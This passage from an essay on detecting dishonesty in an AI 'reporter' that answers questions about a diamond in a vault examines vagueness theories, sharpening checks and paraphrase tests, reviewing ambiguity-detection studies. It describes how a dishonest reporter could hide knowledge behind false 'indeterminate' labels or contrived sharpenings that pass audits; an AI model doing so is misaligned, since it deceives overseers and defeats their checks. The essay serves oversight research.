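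The third question is unnecessary if one sharpening entails the other, as "all" entails "some", because the probability of a split is then always the difference between *a* and *b*. If the two answers are equal, the probability of a split between those two sharpenings is zero, so a reporter that gave 0.5 to both could claim only ignorance.

### What survives on rival theories

According to *epistemicism*, vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know, so vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, holds that people's use of a word fixes its boundary, although nobody could survey all that usage or work out how it does so. If the boundary for "the same diamond" were at 62 per cent of the original carbon, the half-replaced stone would not be the owner's diamond, and "no" would be the true answer, though nobody could know it.

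An epistemicist would therefore reject the claim that the question has no answer, but could keep the label "indeterminate" for questions that no inquiry can settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes *relative* borderline cases, which only some methods fail to settle, from *absolute* ones, which no possible method can settle. Murder inquiries, for example, used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. On an epistemicist reading, "I don't know" fits a relative case and "indeterminate" an absolute one. The sharpenings become the places where the boundary might be, for all anyone could discover, and the arithmetic stays the same.

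Most of the rules for labels also still hold. "Either it is or it isn't" is true, and a claim is borderline exactly when its negation is. *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness*, by Magidor, describes this second rule as widely and probably universally agreed. But Magidor argues that epistemicists should give up the rule that if P and "if P then Q" are both definite, so is Q. Suppose "tall" in fact refers to being over some exact height. Magidor argues that this fact about the word is definite, although nobody could know it. It is also definite that if "tall" refers to being over that height, then people are tall just when they exceed it. Yet the conclusion, that people are tall just when they exceed that height, is a standard example of a borderline claim.

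Williamson accepts the principle and denies that the fact about the word is definite. An auditor might not be able to avoid this dispute by asking only about objects and never about what words refer to, because Magidor finds further possible counterexamples in the debate over which collections of things make up a single object. That debate is close to the question of which atoms make up the diamond.

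Many-valued theories preserve fewer of the rules. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) starts from the same admissible points of view as Fine. It shows how to assign "true" or "false" where they all agree and "neither" where they don't, and then calculate the values of compound sentences using Strong Kleene logic. In that logic, "P or Q" is true only if at least one part is true, and "P and Q" is false only if at least one part is false. "The diamond is in the vault or it isn't" is therefore "neither" for the half-replaced stone. So is "it is the owner's diamond and it is a different stone", which Fine's account makes false.

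Fuzzy logics replace the third value with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. On the usual rule, a conjunction takes the degree of its less true part, so if "Donald is bald" is true to degree 0.5, "Donald is bald and not bald" is too. Dorothy Edgington's theory also uses degrees, but the degree of a compound sentence doesn't depend only on the degrees of its parts, and the theory keeps classical logic.

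| Rule | Supervaluationism | Epistemicism | Strong Kleene and fuzzy logic | Edgington's degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation share the label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "P or not P" stays true | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| If P and "if P then Q" are determinately true, so is Q | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Two indeterminate claims can have a determinately false conjunction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
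| The limits on the probability of a split | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The limits hold under all of these theories because they concern only questions that have already been made precise. Strong Kleene and fuzzy logic give the classical results when every part of a sentence is simply true or false, and the question of whether at least nine tenths of the original carbon is in the vault is about as precise as a question can be. The theories use different terms for a split but imply nearly the same probability of one.

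Philosophers dispute how probability applies to questions that remain vague. Stephen Schiffer holds that if Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, we should be as confident that he is both as we are of each one alone. Normally, adding an independent uncertain claim would lower our confidence. An auditor can avoid taking a view on this by asking the reporter for a probability under each sharpening, rather than a single probability that "the diamond" is there.

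By contrast, breaking one of the disputed rules is weak evidence of dishonesty. A reporter that labels "either it is in the vault or it isn't" as "indeterminate" may have learned from people who talk that way, and even Fine, who counts the sentence as true, accepts that his verdict is counter-intuitive. Answering "yes" to both a claim and its negation isn't always a mistake either. Subvaluationists, whose theory mirrors Fine's, count a sentence as true if at least one sharpening makes it true, so they accept both "the half-replaced stone is the diamond" and "the half-replaced stone isn't the diamond". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments suggesting that people say "both" about borderline cases as readily as "neither". An auditor should find out which convention a reporter follows before marking such answers as contradictions.

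Fine has since moved to a different theory. In *The possibility of vagueness*, he treats vagueness as a feature of a whole range of cases, not of any single one. We have to suspend judgement somewhere in a series running from the untouched stone to the wholly replaced one, but there is no particular stone about which we must. If that is right, a reporter can't be correct in calling one stone indeterminate in itself, and the auditor would have to ask about the series. The theory is less convincing for cases that belong to no obvious series, such as whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. It is hard to see what range of men we would need to consider.

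### When it is unclear which sharpenings count

Everything so far takes the set of admissible sharpenings as given, but "admissible" is vague too. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. "Bald" has borderline cases, and there are also borderline cases of being a borderline case. Fine gives the example of James, who has slightly fewer hairs than his borderline-bald friend Herbert and may be on the border between borderline and plainly bald. The owner's diamond could be in the same position with 8 per cent of its carbon replaced, and there may be no fact about whether "yes" or "indeterminate" is the right label.

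Fine handles higher-order vagueness by letting the set of admissible sharpenings vary, then the set of those sets, and so on. "Either it is in the vault or it isn't" is still true, because it is true on every sharpening, whether or not that sharpening is clearly admissible. It also remains the case that whatever follows from determinate truths is determinately true. But higher-order vagueness removes the guarantee that every label is itself determinate. A claim can then be determinately true without it being determinate that it is, so two honest reporters with the same information could give different labels.

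Fine considers restoring a sharp three-way division by treating anything that looks at all like a borderline case as a clear borderline case. This is a tidy convention for a logician, but a reporter that adopted it would use "indeterminate" as widely as it could, which is also what a reporter with something to hide would want to do.

The choice of sharpenings can matter more than the logic. In the earlier calculation, "gone" meant that nothing of the stone was left. Suppose instead that in the "gone" situations the thief dropped a chip amounting to a hundredth of the diamond. If the chip doesn't count as "some of the stone", the figures stay the same, and the probability of indeterminacy is 0.5. If it does count, "some of the stone remains" is certain, "all of it remains" still has probability 0.2, and the probability of indeterminacy is 0.8. Counting the chip therefore moves 0.3 from a plain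 "no" to "indeterminate", although the reporter has misstated no physical fact about the diamond.

An auditor who misses some admissible sharpenings can still set a lower limit on indeterminacy, because any two that disagree are enough to make a question indeterminate. The auditor can't rely on an upper limit, because an omitted sharpening might disagree with the others about a situation on which they all agree. But the upper limit is the one needed to catch false labels, since these overstate indeterminacy. If the sharpenings run in order from strict to loose, the auditor needs to test only the strictest and the loosest, because every sharpening in between gives the same answer wherever those two agree. The auditor then has to settle how loose the loosest may be.

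People can honestly mistake a question that has an answer for one that doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a snake's tail, which begins where the rib cage ends. Someone who didn't know this might think the question of where the tail begins has no answer, and would accept far too many places as its start. A reporter could make the same honest mistake by accepting "any piece at all" as a standard for whether the diamond is still in the vault, and the rules of consistency couldn't correct it. The auditor needs evidence about how people use the words. Most owners would say that the diamond had gone if they saw a chip on the floor of an otherwise empty vault.

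## Do the answers under each sharpening expose a false claim?

A reporter that labels a question "indeterminate" implies that two admissible sharpenings of the question give different answers about the case at hand. An auditor can ask for those answers and see whether they differ. For example, the auditor could check a reporter that answers "indeterminate" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" even though the predictor represents that the thief swapped the diamond.

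### Running the check

The auditor first records the label and the exact question, so that nobody can later say the reporter was answering a slightly different one. The auditor then lists some sharpenings and turns each into a question that leaves out the disputed words. The sharpening that allows gradual change becomes "Has there been a stone in the vault ever since the owner left hers there, changing only gradually if at all?" The stricter one becomes "Is there a stone in the vault with at least nine tenths of the carbon atoms that hers had?"

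The reporter gets each question in a new session, without the original question, the label, or the other sharpening, but reads the same predictor state both times. In a single session, it could adjust its second answer to fit its first.

The auditor then gives the reporter both sharpenings and asks whether, in this case, someone using one would disagree with someone using the other about what is in the vault now. The auditor asks about this case because different readings of a question can happen to get the same answer, which *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) calls "latent ambiguity". For example, "What is the tallest building in the world?" might mean the highest occupied floor or the highest tip, and one building may win on both. Similarly, a reporter can truthfully say that "the diamond" has several meanings when the diamond is gone under all of them.

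For the fake in the vault, the honest answer under both sharpenings is "no". Because they agree, nothing supports the claim that the question has no determinate answer. To defend that claim, the reporter would have to say something plainly false about carbon atoms or about how the stone changed.

### Reading the answers

The table assumes two sharpenings, both admissible.

| Answers under the two sharpenings | Do they come apart here? | What the auditor can conclude |
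|---|---|---|
| No and no (or yes and yes) | No | These sharpenings refute the label |
| No and no (or yes and yes) | Yes | The reporter has contradicted itself |
| Yes and no | Yes | The answers support the label |
| Yes and no | No | The reporter has contradicted itself |
| I don't know, twice | No | The reporter should have said "I don't know" |
| I don't know, twice | Yes | The label may be right, though the reporter doesn't know what happened |
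| Yes and I don't know | I don't know | The label claims too much |
| Indeterminate under either | Any answer | The sharpening was incomplete, or the reporter is evading |

The refutation in the first row holds only for the two sharpenings listed, because another might give a different answer. The auditor should therefore let the reporter name one that does. If the reporter can't, or names one that no competent speaker would accept, the label fails the check.

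Answering "I don't know" under both sharpenings usually suggests ignorance, but a reporter can be unsure of both answers and still know that they differ. For example, it might know only that someone either replaced all the carbon gradually or ground the diamond to dust and pressed the same dust back into a stone. The auditor can check for this by asking the reporter to describe the situations it has in mind. Two answers of "I don't know" are also odd if the predictor plainly tracks the atoms. A human simulator might give those answers, because someone watching the footage couldn't track the atoms.

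When the reporter answers "indeterminate" to a sharpened question, the auditor may not have sharpened it enough. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, in which a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, in which one meaning has fuzzy edges. "Harmful" can mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful, and even after we settle on emotional harm, it is often unclear whether a particular case qualifies. The word "gradually" in the first vault question is vague in the same way. If someone replaced the carbon over a single weekend, an honest reporter could decline to say whether that was gradual. The auditor would then replace "gradually" with "never losing more than one per cent of its atoms in a day" and ask again. If the reporter still answers "indeterminate" to a question about counting atoms, either it has misunderstood the question or it is avoiding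 it.

A reporter can also contradict itself without being dishonest. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 pairs of English sentences in which linguists marked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. About a third of the pairs have more than one correct label because a sentence is ambiguous, and for these the linguists rewrote the sentence once for each reading. For 76 per cent of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 agreed that the sentence could mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but it contradicted itself on questions where nothing was at stake, so an auditor needs to know how often a reporter does the same on such questions.

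### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Researchers have used much the same procedure to find out whether a language model is unsure because a question is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. Many of them rely on *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), a task with 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Paid annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and rewrote the question to fit each one. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" has one answer for the London premiere (4 November 2001) and another for the general release (16 November). More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers.

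Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, had one model write clarifications of a question and another answer the question under each of them. They then split the uncertainty in the pooled answers into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between clarifications + average uncertainty under each clarification.

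The method measures uncertainty as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. If a reporter is sure of "yes" under one sharpening and sure of "no" under the other, the average probability of "yes" is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. All of it comes from disagreement between the two answers, because the reporter is certain of each. If the reporter instead gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 under each sharpening, the total is still 1 bit, but the answers don't disagree, so the method would attribute all the uncertainty to ignorance.

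It would do the same for the reporter that can't tell whether someone replaced the carbon or remade the stone from its own dust, even though "indeterminate" is certainly correct there. The formula compares the two sets of probabilities but doesn't test whether the sharpenings give different answers within each possible situation. An auditor who used it would still have to check that separately.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 AmbigQA questions, with GPT-3.5 giving the answers. They scored it by how often it ranked an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one, where chance is 50 per cent. With clarifications written by GPT-4, it scored 71.7 per cent. Asking the model how confident it was that the question was ambiguous scored only 55.0. Comparing answers under separate clarifications therefore detected ambiguity better than asking the model directly, which is encouraging for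 the auditor. Progress since then seems to have been slow, as the method scored 72.0 when Nahum and colleagues ran it on AmbigQA with the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Nahum and colleagues argue that a model's answers can mislead when it lacks knowledge. It may give the same guess under every reading, which hides real ambiguity, or give different answers under two clarifications that mean the same thing, which suggests ambiguity where there is none. They propose grouping the clarifications by meaning and measuring how varied the groups are, without asking for any answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, this method scored 63.3 per cent, against 60.9 for the best method that used answers. Most of the gain came from images and database queries, but the two approaches scored nearly the same on AmbigQA, where answers are mostly short facts.

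The auditor needs the answers, because if every reading gives the same answer, the question has a determinate answer however many readings there are. But both errors could occur in the vault example. A reporter that can't follow the carbon might guess "yes" to both sharpened questions because most stones are left alone, which would make a true label look false. Allowing "I don't know" should make this error rarer. A reporter sensitive to wording might answer "yes" and "no" to two versions of one sharpening, which would make a false label look true. The auditor can guard against this by asking each question several times and treating sharpenings that agree on every case as one.

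### Answers that differ without conflicting

A reporter may support its label with several true statements that only look like rival answers. For example, its answers might be that in one sense the diamond is in a van heading north, and in another its setting is still on the pedestal. Together, these statements imply that the diamond is gone.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, build this distinction into their definition. They count a question as ambiguous only if two of its valid answers can't both be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta can't both be the capital of the same Georgia. The Colosseum is in Rome, Italy and Europe all at once, so "Where is the Colosseum?" is not ambiguous. Earlier work had marked 206 questions in the AmbigQA data as ambiguous that don't meet this definition.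 One was about where the oldest bristlecone pine grows, and its supposedly competing answers were a mountain, a state and a country.

Their detector first uses a small classifier to catch malformed questions. For the rest, a language model generates ten answers, and a second model classifies whether each answer implies, contradicts or is compatible with each of the others. Another classifier then uses these results to detect conflict. On factual questions, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the detector's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 61 for ambiguous questions and 86 for unambiguous ones. No rival method scored above 51 for ambiguous questions or 72 for unambiguous ones. These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy, since Lee and colleagues trained and tested it on a benchmark that they had labelled by their own definition. Still, the cruder method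 of counting different answers scored zero on unambiguous questions because it counted every rewording as a new answer.

Language models sometimes make up answers, so the Lee team planted false ones during training to teach the classifier to ignore them. A planted answer tends to contradict all the others, so the contradictions fall in one row and one column of the grid, while real ambiguity spreads them more widely. This training raised the detector's F1 on unambiguous questions from 86.1 to 89.9 in a test that supplied supporting passages where they were available. An auditor can't dismiss a sharpening just because it disagrees with all the others, since a single admissible dissenter is enough for indeterminacy. If a stone has kept 88 per cent of its carbon, nine sharpenings might give "yes" and the nine-tenths rule "no", and the label would be correct. With a fake in the vault, nine might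 give "no" and "whatever the camera shows" might give "yes". The tally is nine to one in both cases, so the auditor has to judge whether the dissenting sharpening is admissible.

### Unclear words and concepts that give out

The questions in these studies are unclear because of their wording. Someone who asks about the capital of Georgia has a country or a state in mind, and she can say which. But the owner of a half-replaced diamond never imagined such a case, so she may have meant nothing that answers the question. AMBROSIA, one of the benchmarks Nahum and colleagues used, includes a category called vagueness, but even there each reading comes with a database query that answers it. Nobody can write such an answer key for the half-replaced diamond, so an experimenter would have to decide which sharpenings are admissible before scoring any answers.

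The models in these studies also had no incentive to make a clear question look unclear, though they sometimes missed a reading or guessed at an answer. There seems to be no published test of the sharpening procedure on a reporter with an incentive to mislead. How well it would work on one depends largely on where the sharpenings come from.

### Who writes the list

An auditor working alone will miss some sharpenings. Even in AmbigQA, where the annotators could read everything relevant, the lists of answers from two people working separately on the same questions had an F1 agreement of only 60.8. Min and colleagues found 47 per cent of questions ambiguous in the training data, which had one annotator per question, and 51 per cent in the development data, which had two annotators and a third person to check their work. They suggest that the single annotators overlooked some readings.

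Many of the ambiguities became visible only after an annotator had read the relevant pages. People are unlikely to ask whether "come out" covers a premiere until they learn that the premiere was on a different day. In the vault example, the relevant facts are in the predictor, where the auditor can't read them. An auditor who has never heard of anyone replacing a diamond's carbon has no reason to include a rule about original atoms. Without that rule, an honest answer of "indeterminate" could fail the check.

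The quality of the list also strongly affects the result. When Hou and colleagues replaced GPT-4's clarifications with those written by AmbigQA's annotators, the score rose from 71.7 to 89.8 per cent. On a second set of questions, with deliberately obvious ambiguities, it rose from 81.3 to 96.7. Some of that gain may be artificial, because the annotators had already decided which questions were ambiguous and their lists reflected those decisions. Even so, poor lists seem to have reduced the method's accuracy much more than poor answers did.

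The reporter could supply the list instead, since it has access to the relevant facts, and a capable reporter may well see real sharpenings that the auditor misses. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the readings a question has from those a given model both knows and can answer, and find that larger models generally cover more of a question's readings. So a sharpening isn't suspicious merely because the auditor didn't think of it. But a reporter with something to hide can choose an eccentric sharpening to create the disagreement between answers that it needs.

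Tang and colleagues propose a method that would catch a careless attempt. They ask a model to list all the plausible answers to a question, write a clarification for each that should lead to that answer, and then answer each clarified question several times. They keep an answer only if the model reliably returns to it. In nearly every setting, this made the remaining answers substantially more accurate, usually with a small loss of coverage. An auditor could ask the reporter for the sharpening under which the diamond is in the vault, and then ask that sharpened question in a fresh context. If the reporter now answers "no", the sharpening doesn't lead to the answer it claimed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors a model makes consistently, so the test can't expose a reporter that repeats the same falsehood each time.

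A third party could write the list of sharpenings. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) uses a separate module to inspect a physicist's instructions before another model turns them into code. The module picks out at most three phrases that could change the result and offers two interpretations of each, with rewrites. A module like this would have no information about what had happened in the vault, so it couldn't tailor its sharpenings to a particular theft. But nothing would prompt it to mention carbon either. One way round this would be to show it fifty invented incidents, with stones split, ground up, swapped and slowly replaced, and have it write sharpenings that cover them all. The auditor would fix the list before the reporter gave any label. Nobody appears to have tried this.

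### Which sharpenings to admit

The auditor has to decide which sharpenings are admissible, however the list of them was produced. *From Knowledge to Conjectures* (2025) notes that in supervaluationism a sharpening must preserve the truth values of settled claims. The auditor can therefore collect cases on which everyone agrees, such as an untouched stone, an empty vault and a fake swapped in overnight, and check whether the sharpening classifies them all correctly. The auditor doesn't need the reporter for this, because the cases are invented and their descriptions are complete.

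The test eliminates "whatever the camera shows" and also sharpenings that build in the answer. Liu and colleagues noticed that models often "clarified" a sentence by adding the conclusion to it. Given "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT added "and therefore does follow his dreams" for one reading and the opposite for the other. Such an addition can be technically correct without identifying what was ambiguous. A reporter could do the same with "the diamond is in the vault if we count the stone on the pedestal as the diamond". That rule gives "yes" for the overnight fake, so it fails the test.

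A cleverer sharpening could pass. For example, the reporter might propose that a stone counts as the owner's diamond if it is the original or if the maintenance crew installed it. This rule gives the right answer for every case in the collection, as long as none involves a maintenance crew. It also gives "yes" for the fake, because the thief was dressed as an electrician. Some rule like this will fit any finite set of cases, so once the auditor has seen the sharpening, they have to invent new cases that test whatever is peculiar about it. If a maintenance crew openly replaced the diamond with glass, this rule would imply that the owner still has her diamond. Most people would say she doesn't, so the sharpening fails.

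Tang and colleagues' definition of a valid clarification would not help with this, although it suits their questions. A clarification must have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. This rules out a question about who voiced Mowgli when the original asked who voiced the snake, because the names differ. When the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the requirement rules out very little. "Is Paris in France?" has the single answer "yes", so it would count as a clarification of any question to which "yes" is a valid answer.

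The auditor can also ask people whether a sharpening is a fair reading of the words. They should know what the owner wanted the diamond for, since an heir and a jeweller may need different rules, but not what happened or who would benefit from each answer. In a similar test in the AmbiEnt study, nine online workers saw each ambiguous sentence with its two real readings and a decoy, which Liu and colleagues made by translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. The workers accepted the real readings 96.7 per cent of the time, but they also accepted 46.7 per cent of the decoys.

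If the workers' judgements were independent, a majority of nine would accept about 42 per cent of decoys. Requiring eight of the nine to agree would cut that to about 1 per cent, while keeping about 97 per cent of real readings. Actual panels would do less well, because a decoy that persuades one worker tends to persuade the others. But some of the decoys were probably fair paraphrases that the workers were right to accept. The experiment supports using a panel with a high threshold for agreement, but it only tested readings of everyday sentences that the workers already understood.

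Both tests become weaker when the reporter uses concepts that the people judging it lack. Suppose the reporter bases a sharpening on a pattern in the crystal for which humans have no word. If the pattern was present in the owner's stone and is absent from every fake anyone has examined, the sharpening passes all the clear cases. It also gives "yes" for the stone now in the vault, which the stricter rule rejects. The concept of "the same diamond" may really not settle this case, or the reporter may have searched through thousands of patterns for one that fits the known cases and gives "yes" for this stone. The panel has no intuitions about crystal patterns to help it choose between these explanations.

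An auditor could count a sharpening only if the owner, once she understands it, agrees that it captures something she cared about. That seems reasonable, since the concept is hers, though it would rule out some honest labels that the reporter couldn't explain. But the owner would have to learn what the pattern is and why it might matter, and the reporter may be the only one available to teach her.

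## What does it show if the label changes under paraphrase?

Two questions that mean the same thing should get the same label, because any fact that settles one also settles the other. An auditor who suspects a false "indeterminate" can reword the question, ask the reporter again in a new session, and compare the labels. The auditor doesn't need to know what is in the vault, but must know that the two wordings mean the same thing. This is harder to establish for vague questions than for precise ones.

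### Three kinds of rewording

Suppose someone has gradually replaced half the diamond's carbon, and the reporter honestly answers "indeterminate" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" The auditor might reword the question in any of these ways.

| Rewording | Example | Honest label |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Is the diamond inside the vault?" | Indeterminate |
| Silent sharpening | "Is all of the owner's original diamond in the vault?" | No |
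| Changed context | "A jeweller is pricing the contents of the vault. Is the diamond in it?" | Probably yes |

A changed label is an inconsistency only if the meaning has stayed the same. A silent sharpening looks like a paraphrase but makes the question more precise, here by adding "all" and "original". Half the original carbon is gone, so an honest reporter would change the label from "indeterminate" to "no". A changed context keeps the question but adds surrounding details that can change the answer. For a jeweller's purposes, for example, the stone on the pedestal is probably the diamond.

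If the stone is a fake, an honest reporter answers "no" to all three. A dishonest one might answer "indeterminate" to the original question and "no" to the silent sharpening, where it has no excuse for saying "indeterminate". But an honest reporter gives the same two answers about the half-replaced stone. An auditor who mistook the sharpening for a paraphrase would fault both reporters for inconsistency.

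Silent sharpenings are easy to miss because admissible sharpenings agree about clear cases. Anyone who thinks only of ordinary burglaries will conclude that "the diamond" and "all of the owner's original diamond" mean the same. Researchers do vet the paraphrases they use to test models. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write paraphrases and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. They kept the rest only if a language model judged that both wordings asked for the same information and another model found that each implied the other. Human annotators agreed for 92 to 98 per cent of about 1,250 pairs. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, as independent judges and dropped a paraphrase if either rejected it.

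For the vault, the auditor should also ask the judges whether the two wordings would give different answers for any possible event. The auditor should give them two cases to consider, a stone that has been half replaced and a stone that has been ground up.

### A paraphraser that picks a reading

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, argue that language models are bad at paraphrasing ambiguous questions. To understand a question well enough to reword it, a model tends to settle on one reading, and its paraphrase then expresses only that reading. If the auditor asked a model to reword the vault question, the model might well produce the silent sharpening above.

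Chen and colleagues wanted to detect ambiguous questions by rewording them and seeing whether a model's answers varied. A paraphrase that removed the ambiguity would defeat the purpose, so they required every edit to be *low-capacity* (it changes very little), *label-preserving* (ambiguous questions stay ambiguous and clear ones stay clear), and *semantics-blind* (whatever makes the edit does not interpret the question).

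Their "black-box" method rewords each question using fixed rules. It swaps a word for a common synonym from a lexical database, expands "Who's" to "Who is", turns "When" into "At what time", or puts "Hey so" or "According to the passage" in front of the question. A "white-box" method uses signals from inside the model to find the words that matter most to its answer, and edits only those. Both methods then pool the answers to all versions of a question and measure how much those answers disagree.

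The tests covered three model families, with text versions of 4 to 27 billion parameters, and four datasets, two with questions about written passages and two with questions about images. The score was AUROC, which measures how often a method ranks an ambiguous question above a clear one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average AUROC, lowest to highest of the three model families |
|---|---|
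| Ask the model whether the question is ambiguous | 0.49 to 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy: how far repeated answers to the unedited question differ in meaning | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| Black-box edits | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| White-box edits | 0.61 to 0.63 |

When Chen and colleagues let a model paraphrase freely on one of the image datasets, AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.637, and answers to the ambiguous questions varied less than they did with no rewording. This supports their argument, but the result comes from a single small model. Having a language model apply the fixed rules also lowered AUROC in all four comparisons, though by less than 0.02 on the text questions.

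The fixed rules can also mislead an auditor. "Hey so" and "According to the passage" suggest different speakers and occasions, so they change the context. A rule that replaced "diamond" with "gem" could alter a question's meaning even though applying it requires no interpretation. Chen and colleagues confirmed that edited questions stayed numerically similar to the originals, but that check might miss a change in meaning, since the vault question would probably also stay similar if someone added "original" to it.

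### What an AUROC of 0.64 means for an audit

At 0.64, the method ranks 36 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. The best single result was 0.79, for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions about images where it was unclear what the question referred to. Even there, at the best cut-off, the detector missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones.

Suppose an auditor has 100 "indeterminate" labels, 80 honest and 20 false, and faults every label whose question this detector calls clear. At the same error rates, the auditor would fault about 24 honest labels and 15 false ones, so most of the accusations would be wrong. The check would fault 30 per cent of honest labels, and in the earlier payoff example, honest labels stopped being worthwhile for the reporter when that rate exceeded about 21 per cent, even with the milder penalty.

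Of the 164 misses, 154 were questions that could refer to more than one thing. For 69 of these, the model gave at most two different answers across all the edits. Chen and colleagues suggest that it sometimes defaults to the most obvious candidate without saying so. A reporter that had defaulted to one meaning of "the diamond" would look just as decisive about a borderline stone.

### Opposite readings of the same evidence

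Chen and colleagues read disagreement across rewordings as a sign of ambiguity, whereas Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, read agreement on a wrong answer as a sign of it. They gave seven models sentences from medical abstracts, along with five paraphrases of each, and asked whether each described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Each model kept choosing the same wrong answer on between 60 and 75 per cent of the questions, and they took this to suggest that those questions were ambiguous.

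Their reasoning has some appeal, since an error that persists through every rewording can't be caused by one phrase. But the models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and six of the seven scored no better than about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. A model that always answered "correlation" would give the same answer to every paraphrase and be wrong on about 66 per cent of the questions, all of which the rule would count as ambiguous. Lithgow-Serrano and his co-authors also found hedges such as "may influence" in many misclassified sentences, but they define "conditional cause" to include hedged causal claims, so such a claim has a right answer.

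Neither pattern alone shows that a question has no determinate answer. Answers can also vary because the model lacks the relevant information, because the task is hard, or by chance. Of the 46 clear questions that Chen and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged, 22 required counting. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. For some models, nearly half the sets of paraphrases produced a mix of correct and incorrect answers, or of attempts and refusals. GPT-4.1 gave mixed results on 15 per cent of school-level maths problems.

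Answers may also stay the same because the model has learned the right answer, is repeating a habit, or has adopted one sharpening without mentioning it. The auditor can't look for consistently wrong answers, because that would require knowing the right ones.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the vault example, because its questions are about whether an ordinary word in an insurance contract covers an awkward case, for example whether a satnav counts as a car "accessory". The study put 138 such cases to 15 models, wording each case in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of "yes or no", some added a negation, and others asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After adjusting for the negations, a model gave the same verdict on all nine versions in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and case. Some of the versions are hard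 even for people, but without the four most troublesome ones, a model still gave the same verdict on the rest only a third of the time.

Yet on the plainest form of the question, three of the models gave the same verdict on all 138 cases because they were barely responding to the differences between them. A model that answered "indeterminate" to everything would also pass every paraphrase check. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and every form of the question allowed only two verdicts, so the results don't show whether an "indeterminate" label would have been more stable.

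### How often labels change anyway

A label may change even when the auditor repeats a question in the same words. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) separated this variation from the effect of wording. It gave four models seven versions of each question and sampled five answers to each version. On one set of questions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 per cent when it was different. Wording made a clear difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The auditor needs to measure both rates for the reporter, using questions on which it has nothing to hide.

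Replies that give no answer can be especially unstable. Faghih and colleagues had models write their own paraphrases of a question before answering it. With Qwen3 8B, this cut the share of questions not attempted from 49 to 20 per cent. Correct answers rose only from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent, so nearly all the extra attempts were wrong. GPT-4o instead declined more often. Neither model had an evident reason to conceal anything.

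Newer results look steadier but are limited. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* asked models what they would deal with first in a given situation, and found no statistically reliable change under paraphrase in the overall choices of four models. But overall rates can stay the same while individual answers change. Faghih and colleagues found one case in which the majority verdict across paraphrases differed from the original on 23 per cent of questions, while accuracy stayed exactly the same. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found no detectable loss of accuracy when it paraphrased questions for four pathology models, yet 8 to 23 per cent of the answers changed. The auditor should therefore compare labels question by question.

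*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude as judges of whether documents were up to date. When the judges also received a record with gaps in it, they missed faults they had caught from the documents alone. Rewording the gap did not help any judge catch those faults again. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or giving it a lower standing, helped them catch most or all of the faults again, but false alarms also returned. The experiment used only 24 pairs of documents, so it could have missed a small effect of wording. But it suggests that an auditor of recent models should worry more about changes in context than changes in wording.

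### Alarming words and high stakes

Paraphrase checks are best suited to catching labels that depend on something other than the facts. "Is the diamond absent from the vault?" and "Is the diamond missing from the vault?" mean much the same thing, but "missing" sounds more like a crime. If the reporter repeatedly answers "yes" to the "absent" version and "indeterminate" to the "missing" version, the alarming word is probably affecting its answers.

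The label might also change depending on who seems to be asking. In the pathology tests, a single line describing a persona significantly changed the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-VL. To check for this, the auditor could present the same question as coming from a trainee and then from a director, as long as both want the answer for the same purpose. A jeweller and an heir would be unsuitable because their purposes differ, so an honest reporter may answer them differently.

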